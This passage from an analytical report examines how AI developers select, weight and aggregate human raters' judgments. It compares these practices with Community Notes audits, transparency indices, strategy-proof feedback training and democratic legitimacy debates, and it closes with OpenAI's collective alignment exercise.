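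Different definitions lead to very different panels. If a panel of 100 mirrored the world's population, about 18 members would come from India and four from the United States. If it mirrored a company's paying customers, the proportions could easily be reversed. A panel with one member for each country would need nearly 200 seats and would give Iceland as much influence as India. Leximin can find the fairest lottery for any of these quotas, but the panel's organizers have to choose which quotas to use.

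Categories such as left and right, or levels of education, also differ in meaning between countries, and a question about religion or sexuality that is routine in one place may be dangerous to answer in another. The invitation stage also needs a list of people to invite, and nobody has a list of everyone a developer's model affects, though the developer does have a list of its account holders.

The problem is smaller for a system with a limited purpose. A hospital in Leeds that wants feedback on a chatbot for its patients can set quotas from patient records and send invitations at random, much as a city does. For a general-purpose model, a developer could run panels in several countries and report their results separately. It would still have to choose the countries and decide what to do when the panels disagree.

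### Assigning prompts to raters

Every member of an assembly hears the same evidence and answers the same questions, but each annotator sees only a small share of the prompts. A representative group of annotators can therefore still produce unrepresentative judgments of particular prompts.

Suppose 100 annotators include ten members of a minority, and three randomly chosen annotators judge each of 1,000 prompts. About 73% of the prompts will have no annotator from the minority. That may do little harm when a prompt asks how to format a recipe, but when a prompt asks for a joke about the minority, most likely none of the three people judging the response will belong to it.

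The developer could reserve one of the three places on every prompt for a member of the minority. Those ten people would then have to make 100 judgments each, or 1,000 in total, while the other 90 annotators made about 22 each. The minority would also supply a third of the judgments despite being a tenth of the panel. To bring its share back to a tenth, the developer would have to weight each of its judgments by 0.3 and each of the others by 1.35. Dividing the work this way therefore creates the same conflict between representation and equal treatment that assemblies face when they fill seats.

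A cheaper approach is to reserve places only on prompts where a small trial suggests that groups are likely to disagree. Within each group, a lottery should decide who judges which prompts. This gives everyone in the group the same chance of judging controversial prompts, which matters because an annotator who receives only uncontroversial ones has almost no influence on the model. Letting annotators choose their own prompts would bring back self-selection, because the people with the strongest opinions about a subject would tend to choose prompts about it.

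### Alternatives to a lottery

Assemblies hold a lottery because seats are limited and discussion is difficult in a large group. Annotators rarely discuss anything, so a developer with 100 willing raters can use all their ratings instead of selecting 10 raters, and correct any imbalance among them with weights.

In the pool of 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates, a weight of 0.625 for each graduate and 2.5 for each non-graduate gives the two groups equal influence. The weights have the same four-to-one ratio as the chances in the lottery, so each person's expected influence on the total is the same under both methods, at 0.625% for a graduate and 2.5% for a non-graduate. The lottery gives people unequal chances of taking part but counts all participants equally, while weighting includes everyone but counts some people more than others.

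Weighting uses much more information than a panel of ten does. Uneven weights make the average less precise, but the 100 weighted ratings still give an average about as precise as 64 equally weighted ones would, by the usual formula (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares). However, weighting is unreliable when a group has very few raters. If one rater in 100 represents a tenth of the population, that person's answer gets 10% of the total weight, even if it is careless.

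Developers pay their raters, so they can use another method that suits AI feedback better than either of these. They can keep recruiting until they have 50 graduates and 50 non-graduates, which gives the full precision of 100 ratings without weights. Payment also attracts people who have no interest in the subject, which avoids some of the self-selection that skews an assembly's pool. Assemblies usually pay their members too, but they cannot recruit from a large standing pool of workers. However, everyone in such a pool has chosen to do online piecework, and quotas on age and education will not correct for that choice. People who want the work also have the same reason as volunteers for a climate panel to misreport their characteristics.

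Simulated raters, whose judgments a model predicts from those of real people, can replace the most recruitment. They also remove the need to choose which prompts each rater judges, because they can judge all of them. However, adding simulated raters does not add information about the people they represent. An approval rate estimated from the ratings of 20 real non-graduates is typically off by about 11 percentage points. If a model's predictions for non-graduates are wrong by ten points in the same direction, an estimate from 10,000 simulated non-graduates will also be wrong by ten points, and their close agreement will make it look far more certain than it is.

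| Method | Who takes part | Where people are treated unequally | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery with quotas | A few volunteers | In their chance of a seat | Volunteers differ from others in their group |
| Weighting | All available raters | In how much each rating counts | A group has few raters or none |
| Paid recruitment to quotas | Enough raters from each group | In their chance of being hired | Online workers differ from others in their group |
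| Simulated raters | The people whose ratings trained the model | In how accurately the model predicts them | The model misjudges a group |

For ordinary comparisons of responses, paid recruitment with quotas is the best starting point, with light weighting to correct any remaining imbalance. Choosing people by lottery makes more sense when they must work together, for example to write principles or decide which prompts need special care. Simulated raters can fill gaps between prompts that a group has judged, provided the developer regularly checks the predictions against new ratings from that group. Groups with the fewest raters need this check most, so simulation reduces the number of ratings a developer has to collect, but the developer still has to recruit people from those groups.

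## Audits and documents on publishing the aggregation rules

A developer can recruit a balanced set of raters and still not count their judgments as promised. Civic systems can publish both the counting rule and the ballots, so that anyone who doubts a result can repeat the count. Outsiders have repeated the Community Notes count many times. AI developers publish a good deal about how they want their models to behave, but much less about whose judgments they collect and how they combine those judgments.

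### Recomputing Community Notes decisions

X releases the notes, the ratings, contributors' enrolment records and each note's status history. Contributors appear under pseudonymous identifiers. With these files and the scoring code, an outsider can run the algorithm and compare its results with the ones X used.

*Request a Note* (2025) reports that 99.7% of the recomputed statuses matched. This is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because X displays only about one note in ten, so guessing that it displayed none would be right about 90% of the time. But even if every mismatch involved a displayed note, the mismatches would amount to only about 3% of displayed notes, so the result is still good evidence that X uses the code it publishes.

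The code also shows how much of the system lies outside the basic formula. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) ran the code unmodified and attributed 89.4% of published notes to the core algorithm and three major variants. Other parts of the system accounted for the rest, so an auditor with only the formula could not have explained why those notes were published.

Outsiders have used the same files to find faults. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the shortage of notes on polarising posts, and *Two Fault Lines* found the line of disagreement that the scoring model omits. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) ran the production code on the complete data from January 2021 to December 2025 and concluded that a small group of very active contributors affects whether notes keep their status.

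X does not have to correct the faults that outsiders find in its algorithm, whereas a city that miscounts a binding vote may face a legal challenge. Openness does let outsiders check whether a problem persists. Chuai and colleagues counted the displayed notes that later disappeared, but their data end in July 2024. In March 2025, X documented the extra delay for notes likely to lose approval. Anyone can repeat the count on later data to see whether fewer notes now disappear, without asking X for permission or relying on its own figures.

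X's release contains only the latest snapshot, which is a serious gap. *Two Fault Lines* used the rating file of 14 June 2026, which X no longer offers. Another team can repeat the method but cannot download the same ratings, and nobody can tell from the current release alone whether earlier ratings have changed. X could easily fix this by keeping dated archives.

### What AI developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of AI companies. It scores 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what each company discloses. The average score was about 41.

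Three groups of indicators are relevant here. Four indicators on behaviour policy cover permitted and prohibited behaviour, the desired style of response, the standing instructions the model receives, and whether users can see its intermediate reasoning. Twelve on data acquisition cover, among other things, where a company gets new human-generated data, what instructions it gives the people who produce it, and how it pays them. Five on data properties include one on whether any third party has direct access to the data. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of indicators.

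| Developer and model | Behaviour policy (of 4) | Data acquisition (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 4 | 12 | 5 |

The five best-known developers all disclose most of what the index covers on intended behaviour, but little about the data behind it. The scores are for models from the first half of 2025, which the companies have since replaced, so they indicate each company's disclosure habits rather than describe its current products.

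Anthropic publishes its constitution and OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, so a user who gets a strange answer can check whether the developer intended that kind of behaviour. Neither document discloses how many annotators judged the answers used in training or what happened when they disagreed.

AI companies say little in their own documents about the people who give feedback. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, which describes the model and its testing. The card lists "data provided by data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the sources of training data, along with data from users who agreed to let Anthropic train on it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 mentions "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The card's entire account of the training data is one sentence, which Open Future's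 *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reproduces.

OpenAI used to disclose more. Its 2022 InstructGPT paper gave the approximate number of contractors and explained how the company selected them. But Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists o3's main sources of new human-generated data as "Not disclosed".

Meta's Community Alignment dataset lets outsiders test rules for combining judgments, but releasing a research dataset is different from releasing the feedback used to train a product. Llama 4 scored only one out of five points on data properties. According to Wan and colleagues, that point was for disclosing the size of its training data.

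None of the 100 indicators directly covers how a company combines the judgments of raters who disagree. The closest ones concern data processing and the objectives of each training stage. IBM's total of 95, the highest in the index's history, therefore doesn't show that it has published an aggregation rule. Anthropic got credit for at most three of the 34 indicators on how it built its model, all concerning data acquisition. It got none for describing its training stages and objectives, where such a rule would most naturally appear.

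The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two figures are hard to compare because Wan and colleagues made several indicators stricter, added 55 new ones and kept only nine unchanged. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Cooperation affects the scores, which rose by almost ten points on average after companies responded to the initial assessment.

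Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits, which give companies an understandable commercial reason not to describe their training data. But a developer could publish its rules for combining feedback, such as taking the majority of three annotators and then fitting a Bradley–Terry model, without revealing any training documents. Competitors might learn something from the rules, but much less than they would from the data.

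### Why a published rule explains less about an AI model

A resident can check a small Equal Shares count with pencil and paper. Community Notes is harder to check because the software must estimate the viewpoints of more than a million raters, but it still gives each note a score, which X compares with published thresholds. Someone who wonders why a note is missing can look up its ratings, run the code and find, for example, that it scored 0.37 when it needed 0.40. They can also delete one contributor's ratings and run the code again to see whether the decision changes.

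Suppose instead that a constitution calls for balanced answers on political questions, and a user gets a one-sided answer about rent control. The annotators may have preferred one-sided answers. The reward model may have learned to favour a confident tone, or the developer may have set β so high that a slight preference in the data became a near-certainty in the output. Another principle, such as answering directly, may have outweighed balance. The user can cite the constitution to call the answer a mistake, but can't tell from it which of these caused the mistake.

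To test the effect of one annotator's judgments, an auditor would have to remove them and retrain the reward model, then the language model. This is expensive. Two training runs on identical data can also produce somewhat different models, so the auditor would need several runs to separate the annotator's influence from chance. Outsiders usually can't do even one run. Most developers release models without the code used to build them, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises Stanford's annual AI Index. Among the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored, only IBM released code that lets others train and run its model.

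Publishing the code would not fully solve the problem either. A reward model stores what it has learned in a very large number of parameters, each shaped by many judgments. Someone reading them could not tell that an answer won because, say, 14 of 20 annotators preferred a similar one. Community Notes also learns its scores from data, but each score directly affects whether X displays a particular note, whereas a reward score only influences later training.

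### What would make AI feedback easier to check

Releasing feedback data would let outsiders repeat the step that combines people's judgments. The release would need to include the prompts, the responses, the choices and a pseudonymous identifier for each annotator. Researchers could then count how often annotators disagreed, fit a reward model, and test whether a bridging or proportional rule would have ranked the responses differently. The identifiers, which bridging needs anyway, would also show whether a few people supplied most of the judgments.

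Privacy limits how much a developer can release. An identifier linked to age, country, religion and a hundred written explanations may identify an annotator. The developer could publish broad age bands, leave out the explanations, or let approved researchers work with the full file on a secure computer. The last option protects annotators better but lets fewer people check the work.

The developer also has to publicly commit to a rule in advance, because otherwise outsiders can describe the model's behaviour but cannot tell whether the developer has followed its rule. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 annotators preferred answer A, and a model trained with β at 5 gave that answer 98.6% of the time. That would roughly satisfy a majority rule but clearly violate a proportional one.

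An auditor can then test whether the finished model's behaviour matches the rule. If the rule calls for a 70–30 split, the auditor could ask the same question 400 times and expect about 280 answers of type A. Chance would usually move this number by no more than 18 either way. The model trained with β at 5 would give about 394, so the test would easily detect the difference. The auditor needs only ordinary access to the model, not its parameters or training code.

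The auditor should keep some test prompts secret, because a developer could train the model to pass on known ones. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its evaluations, so outsiders currently have little protection against such training. The auditor must also know which version of the model gave the answers. All 13 companies publish a log of changes, but six, including Meta and xAI, do not disclose a protocol for numbering and retiring versions.

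Outsiders can use the data and the rule to recompute the intended result, and the tests to check whether the finished model produces it. They could not tell from the tests alone whose preferences the intended result reflected, or from the data alone whether later training had overridden that result.

### Whether published rules invite gaming

The main objection to publishing a rule is that people who know it can manipulate it. Suppose three raters score an answer, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. If the developer uses the mean, the answer scores 5. The first rater thinks this is too high and reports 0 instead of 3, which lowers the mean to 4.

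If the developer uses the median, the middle of the three ratings, the answer scores 6 whether the first rater reports 3, 0 or any other number, because the other two ratings are both 6. More generally, a rater whose honest rating is below the median can change the median only by reporting a number above it, which moves the result further from their honest rating. The median is strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting, when people rate on a single scale and want the result as close as possible to their own rating.

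The example weakens the case for secrecy. The first rater can manipulate the mean knowing only that low ratings tend to lower the score, so keeping the rule secret would barely hinder them. Publishing a median rule would give that rater nothing to exploit. Secrecy protects more when manipulation requires detailed knowledge, as it does with a bridging algorithm.

The median provides this protection because it does not depend on how far ratings are from the middle. If 51 raters give an answer 6 and 49 give it 0, the median is 6 and the mean is 3.06. The 49 could not lower the median however strongly they objected, so a developer who wants to protect large minorities may reasonably prefer the mean.

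A dishonest rater also has more influence when there are fewer raters. On a scale from 0 to 10, one dishonest rater among three can move the mean by up to 3.3 points, while one among 1,000 can move it by at most 0.01. AI developers who collect only a few judgments per response are therefore much more vulnerable to a single manipulator than a city that counts thousands of ballots.

### The cost of making feedback training strategy-proof

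Answers differ in many ways at once, so honest reporting is harder to ensure than it is on a single scale. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators. For illustration, one can be taken to care only about brevity and the other only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on each quality, and answer B scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for warmth. The training method chooses the answer with the highest total value to both annotators.

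| | Total for A | Total for B | Chosen answer | Real value to the first annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both annotators are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 | A | 0.50 |
| The first claims to dislike warmth | 0.50 | 0.75 | B | 0.75 |

The first annotator doesn't mind warmth but claims to dislike it as much as they like brevity, which cancels out A's value in their reported preferences. Those preferences are consistent, so the developer has no obvious reason to doubt them. The annotators' real total benefit falls from 1 to 0.75.

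Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, for one recently proposed training method, a single dishonest annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. They also prove that with k annotators, no strategy-proof method (one in which annotators can't gain by lying) can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average benefit. The guarantee is therefore at most 20% with five annotators and 1% with 100, however many comparisons each one makes.

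The proof treats training as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting rules that nobody can manipulate. In the form used here, such a rule must either always follow one particular voter, which may leave everyone else with nothing they value, or always choose between the same two options, which may both be nearly worthless to everybody.

This worst-case result applies to methods that must work for every possible set of preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid it by restricting the problem and accepting a small incentive to lie. Their method fits a separate set of preference weights for each annotator and takes the median weight for each feature of an answer. To allow for uncertainty, it evaluates each possible model on the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

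The upper bound on what an annotator can gain by lying is then proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per annotator, so four times as many comparisons cut it in half. The loss in average benefit has two parts. One falls as the number of annotators, k, rises, but the other is proportional to k/√n. If a developer recruits ten times as many annotators, each must make 100 times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

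The method also makes two demanding assumptions: that an answer's value to each annotator is a weighted sum of known features, and that the model can adjust each feature independently. In real text, adding detail usually makes an answer longer, so a developer can't maximize both detail and brevity. The result is a useful direction for research, but it does not yet give developers a rule they can publish and safely assume nobody will game.

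### Coordinated raters and the case for openness

Coordination is a bigger threat to Community Notes than individual exaggeration. A campaign group or a government could use many accounts to suppress notes it dislikes, and the published code would help it plan.

In the simplified scoring model from earlier, a note scores 0.59 if ten honest raters, five on each side of the viewpoint line, all find it helpful. Four hostile accounts on one side could push it below the threshold of 0.40 by rating it unhelpful. With 100 honest raters, the attackers would need 34 accounts. If they had accounts on both sides, they would need three against ten honest raters and about 25 against 100.

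The real system is harder to attack. Its second round of scoring excludes contributors whose ratings too often disagree with the eventual verdicts, so attackers would first have to build up a good record for their accounts. Getting a false note displayed is harder than hiding a true one, because attackers would need supporters on both sides. They can use the published code here too, to work out what rating history would place an account on the side they want.

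Publishing the ratings also helps people look for manipulation, because it reveals accounts that repeatedly vote together on the same notes. A researcher can remove those accounts, rerun the algorithm and list the notes whose status changes, which measures the effect of the suspected campaign. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* was possible because this kind of data is public. If the ratings were secret, only X could do this work. Because the data are pseudonymous, outsiders can identify suspicious voting but usually cannot tell who controls the accounts. X can investigate further with login records and other private information.

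For AI feedback, the balance depends on who can submit it. Someone who wants to manipulate paid annotation must first get hired, and the developer decides which prompts they see. They cannot send 30 accounts to one chosen answer, so publishing the rule gives them little extra power. Feedback from ordinary users is easier to manipulate because anyone can open several accounts and choose what to rate. Anthropic and OpenAI list user data among their training sources, but it is unclear from the brief descriptions in their system cards how much influence user ratings have.

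A developer can publish its aggregation rule without revealing everything that would help an attacker. It could release past judgments after a delay and keep private its current prompt assignments, test prompts and methods for detecting fake accounts. Outsiders could still check the count afterwards, but an attacker would have to act without knowing which judgments would matter.

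## Philosophical arguments on democratic authority

A developer who borrows a city's voting rule doesn't acquire the city's authority to bind people to the result. In Wieliczka, 18% of voters got none of the projects they had chosen, yet the result still applied to them, and it would have applied even if the losing projects were better. A developer could publish its rule for combining feedback, follow it exactly, and still have no good answer for a user who asks why strangers' ratings should decide what the model will do for them.

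### Why a city vote binds the people who lost

Philosophers disagree about what gives a vote this force, but five features of a city vote account for much of it. The law defines the public that decides. Each member has an equal vote, so the losers have as much say as the winners. The council has legal power over the budget and has delegated part of it to the voters. The city will vote again, and the losers may win next time. Residents can also challenge an unlawful result in court or vote the council out.

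Coyne (2026) explains in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that many people think majority rule gives dissenters a reason to comply, particularly when votes on other issues give them more chances to win. Someone who sides with the majority on 60% of issues has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing ten unrelated votes in a row. But a group that loses on every issue gains nothing from further votes, and Coyne cites Arash Abizadeh, who has written about such persistent minorities, as a sceptic.

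AI feedback meets few of these conditions. A general-purpose model has no defined public, though a hospital's chatbot does. A developer can give its annotators equal votes, but it hires and dismisses them, and people it doesn't hire have no vote. No law or elected body has given annotators the power to decide. They may judge hundreds of prompts without learning which side won, and nothing obliges the developer to ask them again. A user who dislikes the result can complain or switch to a competitor, but cannot make anyone rule on the complaint.

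A developer could fix some of this alone. It could choose participants by lottery from its account holders, give them equal votes, tell them the results and hold a vote every year. But it could not give itself a legal mandate, and any appeal body it set up would depend on its continued cooperation. Being able to switch to a competitor reduces the need for an appeal, but only for people who choose which AI system they deal with, unlike job applicants whose applications an employer sorts with AI.

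### Three roles for annotators

These gaps matter most if annotators are supposed to decide something. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators might have and argues that developers rarely make clear which one they intend.

Suppose a chatbot's designers ask 100 annotators whether it should repeat offensive words from popular songs. If the annotators' role is extension, they apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge, and a designer who disagrees can overrule them. If their role is evidence, they give the designers new information about the facts or about what a community thinks. The designers would be irrational to ignore this information, but they can weigh it against other evidence. If the annotators have authority, their choice gives the designers a reason to act because of who the annotators are, whether or not they are right.

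Each role requires a different way of collecting and combining judgments:

| Role | Whom to select | A suitable question | How to check the work | How to combine the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare it with the designers' own answers | A yes or no is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | See whether annotators agree | A yes or no is usually enough |
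| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Don't expect agreement with one another or with the designers | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Don't expect agreement with one another or with the designers | Find a rule that is fair, with majority rule as the starting point |

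If 70 of the 100 annotators want the chatbot to leave the words out, a designer who treats the annotators as an extension can regard the other 30 as mistaken and record a no. If the annotators are evidence about the community, the finding is the 70% share, and recording only a no would lose most of that information. If they have authority, the designer needs to explain why it is fair for the 70 to decide for everyone. Coyne adds that, in the evidence and authority roles, designers may need to weight responses by group when a minority's preferences differ greatly from the majority's.

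Coyne finds all three roles in published work. He treats OpenAI's InstructGPT mainly as extension, because its team wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and tended to reject applicants who agreed with the team less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's early work on a helpful and harmless assistant is closer to evidence, because the team let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter workers by agreement. He places *Jury Learning* under authority because it requires an explicit choice of whose judgments count. However, a practitioner makes that choice, so the jurors' authority comes from the practitioner.

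Some of the roles a developer might give annotators are incompatible. For example, it can't consistently treat annotators as representatives of the public and also remove those who disagree with its staff. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company advertises its annotators' independence but keeps most of the control, so that it only appears to share responsibility for harmful outputs.

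He recommends choosing the annotators' role separately for each question. They should supply evidence about the facts when the question concerns a drug dose, and evidence about community standards when it concerns offensive lyrics. For a chatbot's tone, the company can use them as an extension of its own judgment, since it has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. He recommends giving annotators authority over political controversies, such as whether a model should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. He accepts that the winner is a matter of fact, but argues that declining to answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy. This example is awkward for his view, because a majority that voted for declining would deny everyone else a true answer.

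### Coyne's two conditions for authority

Coyne doesn't think a lone annotator has any authority. He suggests that a group of annotators can acquire it if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer consents to their authority. The first condition draws on philosophers who argue for choosing legislators by lottery instead of by election. The annotators would form a "mini-legislature" whose decisions always give the developer a reason to adjust its model.

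Coyne replies to three objections. The first is that "authority" is too grand a word for people rating text on a screen. He replies that he means only the ability to give others somewhat binding reasons that don't depend on superior knowledge. The second is that annotators who judge whether an answer is harmful can only supply evidence of harm. He replies that many prompts are so open-ended, and many cases so hard, that annotators are making a decision rather than reporting a fact. The third is that annotators answer to the developer and so cannot have authority over it. He replies that organisations can create bodies with power over themselves, as governments do when they set up independent agencies.

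These replies show that annotators could have authority over a developer, but it is less clear that they could have authority over the public. Suppose a supermarket promises to let a random panel of residents set its opening hours, and the panel votes to close at six. The supermarket now has a duty to close at six because it consented to the arrangement. Residents who work late gave no such consent. They have to put up with the decision, but the vote gives them no reason to stop asking for longer hours or to avoid a rival that stays open.

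The lottery is meant to fill this gap, but random selection alone is not enough. Nobody thinks a 60% majority in a newspaper poll obliges a city's other residents to do anything, even if the sample was perfectly random. A legislature chosen by lottery would have more authority than a poll because a constitution would give it powers and limit them, and courts could review its decisions. Coyne's conditions leave out that legal setting. They also let the developer choose the values annotators vote on and the rule for counting the votes, as he acknowledges.

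His conditions are still useful as a minimum. A company that won't promise to follow the result, or that consults an unrepresentative group, can't claim that the participants had authority even over the company.

### Whether public input makes AI values legitimate

The case for public input starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about which values are correct, and even about whether any are. As Steingrüber and Baum (2025) explain in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, developers therefore cannot justify a model's rules by showing that the rules follow from the correct values. Supporters of democratic approaches hope to fill this "justificatory gap" with a political justification, namely that the people affected by the rules had a say in them.

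Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising version of this argument concerns coercion, but that it depends on four claims:

- A developer can coerce users through the values it gives a model.
- Coercion of this kind would be illegitimate.
- A democratic process could justify it.
- Leaving the choice to experts in ethics could not avoid it.

The first claim is open to doubt. A novelist whose chatbot refuses to write a violent scene can write it unaided or use another chatbot, so calling the refusal coercion would be a stretch. The claim would be more plausible if one company supplied nearly all AI systems, or if every company adopted the same rule. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts and the public may each be insufficient alone, and favour combining the two, with institutional safeguards against AI monopolies. For example, the public could identify the considerations that matter,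 and experts could add any the public had missed.

A more modest view is that public input is only evidence. People may know better than experts what is good for them, and large groups can be more reliable than individuals. Condorcet's jury theorem formalizes the second idea. If each voter is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right just 2% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters almost never meet the theorem's assumptions, though weaker versions exist. The theorem also applies to groups of experts. If 11 experts are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 92% of the time. Finally, the theorem assumes that there is a correct answer, which is in doubt when people disagree about values.

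Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov are more sceptical of current methods. According to Steingrüber and Baum, Schuster and Kilov argue that the proposals for democratic alignment all rely on procedures that are not democratic, namely crowdsourced moral judgments, RLHF and constitutional AI. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques for building values into a model, not for choosing the values. The public could write a constitution by vote, or a panel of philosophers could write one, and a company could train a model on either.

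The reply is correct in principle but doesn't describe what usually happens. When a company asks annotators which of two answers they prefer and trains on the results, nobody has chosen the values beforehand. Instead, the choice of annotators and the method of combining their judgments determine the values. Schuster and Kilov's objection therefore still applies to companies that present this process as a democratic choice.

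Another position is that legitimacy must come from public institutions, because a company that consults the public still picks the question and the participants and decides whether to listen. Bachmann and colleagues partly agree, in that they consider public regulation necessary, but they propose complementing it with collective decisions within AI development. They also argue that some groups' preferences may deserve more weight at certain stages, and that a democratic process, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, should set those weights. Otherwise, developers could use technical arguments to override what the public wanted. Someone would still have to set up that council and choose its members. A company has to make the first choice itself, whereas a city can rely on existing law.

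Public institutions have limits too, because a national parliament's authority stops at the border, while people in many countries may use the same model. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) argue that companies and international bodies, as well as governments, can commission democratic processes, and that these can work for populations of any size, including a global one. Companies therefore have good reason to consult people whom no single parliament represents, but consultation doesn't give companies a mandate or give those people a way to appeal. The case for public institutions is the strongest of these positions where a model's answers can harm people who never agreed to use it, because only public institutions can give those people an enforceable right to object.

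### Levels of public power

Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels Framework is a scale for describing how much power an organisation has handed over. Their running example is a set of rules on how AI systems may try to persuade people.

| Level | Who controls the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company writes them alone |
| 1 | The public makes recommendations, which the company interprets as it wishes |
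| 2 | The public writes usable rules, which take effect unless the company vetoes or amends them by criteria or a process set in advance |
| 3 | The public's rules take effect and the company cannot veto them |
| 4 | A binding process starts automatically in specified circumstances |
| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place |

On this scale, Austria's climate assembly was at about level 1, because it made recommendations to Parliament. Poland's participatory budgets are nearer to level 4, because national law requires major cities to hold them and councils commit to funding the winners. One company can be at different levels for different decisions. For example, it might let its staff choose the tone but be bound by a public vote on political persuasion.

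A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a company that binds itself to a poor process may bind itself to a bad decision. They assess the quality of a process separately, by asking whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether the organisation can commit itself to the outcome. They also consider conditions outside the process, such as whether the relevant public knows about and accepts it, and whether anyone can hold the organisation to account. These conditions are closer to the city's five features than Coyne's two are.

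Even level 3 has an exception for decisions that are technically or legally infeasible. This is reasonable, since a developer can't carry out a decision it doesn't know how to implement. But whoever judges feasibility has considerable power, because a company could call an expensive or unwelcome rule infeasible.

### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

In February 2025, OpenAI described pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said it wanted to consider much broader public input. Later that year, it asked the public about the rules in its Model Spec and published an unusually full account of what it did with the answers.

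For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 English-reading people across 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking. Participants didn't read or vote on the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec. An AI model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI cautions that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the Spec, so the 80% partly reflects that training rather than the Spec's text.

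Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher and an automated system each turned them into proposed changes to the Spec, and OpenAI's internal review decided which to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, describes three of the outcomes:

- **Adopted:** a clarification that the model may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic or politician, provided it doesn't exploit the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them.
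- **Rejected for now:** a proposal to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences, which many participants favoured. OpenAI cited the risk of large-scale individual targeting.
- **Deferred:** a proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults, which a large share of participants supported. OpenAI already intended to allow it but said it needed more work on safeguards.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports the change to the rules on political content.

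There is a good argument for the rejection. Participants ranked responses to individual prompts, and a single tailored message may look harmless even if a million of them would not. OpenAI acknowledges that the study was not designed to capture such wider effects. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about the policy as a whole, and a company that treats participants' ratings as evidence can justifiably set them aside for that reason.

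OpenAI could not have done so if the participants had authority. They came from a varied but not random pool, and OpenAI did not promise to follow their views, so the exercise fails Coyne's second condition and probably his first. The exercise was at level 1 by the definitions of Ovadya and colleagues. To reach level 2, OpenAI would have had to adopt the proposals by default or reject them using criteria or a process set in advance. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

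OpenAI opened its account by saying that no single institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone, but one institution made every final decision in the process it described. OpenAI did explain who decided and listed "legitimacy concerns" among the limitations, so it would be unfair to call this responsibility laundering.

The next round collected better evidence without giving participants more power. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, released about 15,000 criteria for good answers, rated, and in many cases written, by the original participants. The team then showed new responses to 685 returning participants and 297 new ones. Participants preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, and the team says it often reflects the dominant perspectives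 among participants. They present the data as a tool for studying disagreement and diagnosing models, and say the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

OpenAI still controls the Model Spec. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, and people from several departments approve the final version. Public feedback is one of several sources of ideas. In a later post on training models to have beneficial traits, OpenAI wrote that deciding which values AI should embody "requires societal deliberation and collective input", which suggests that it doesn't think its own consultations have settled the question.

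### Civic practices that depend on authority

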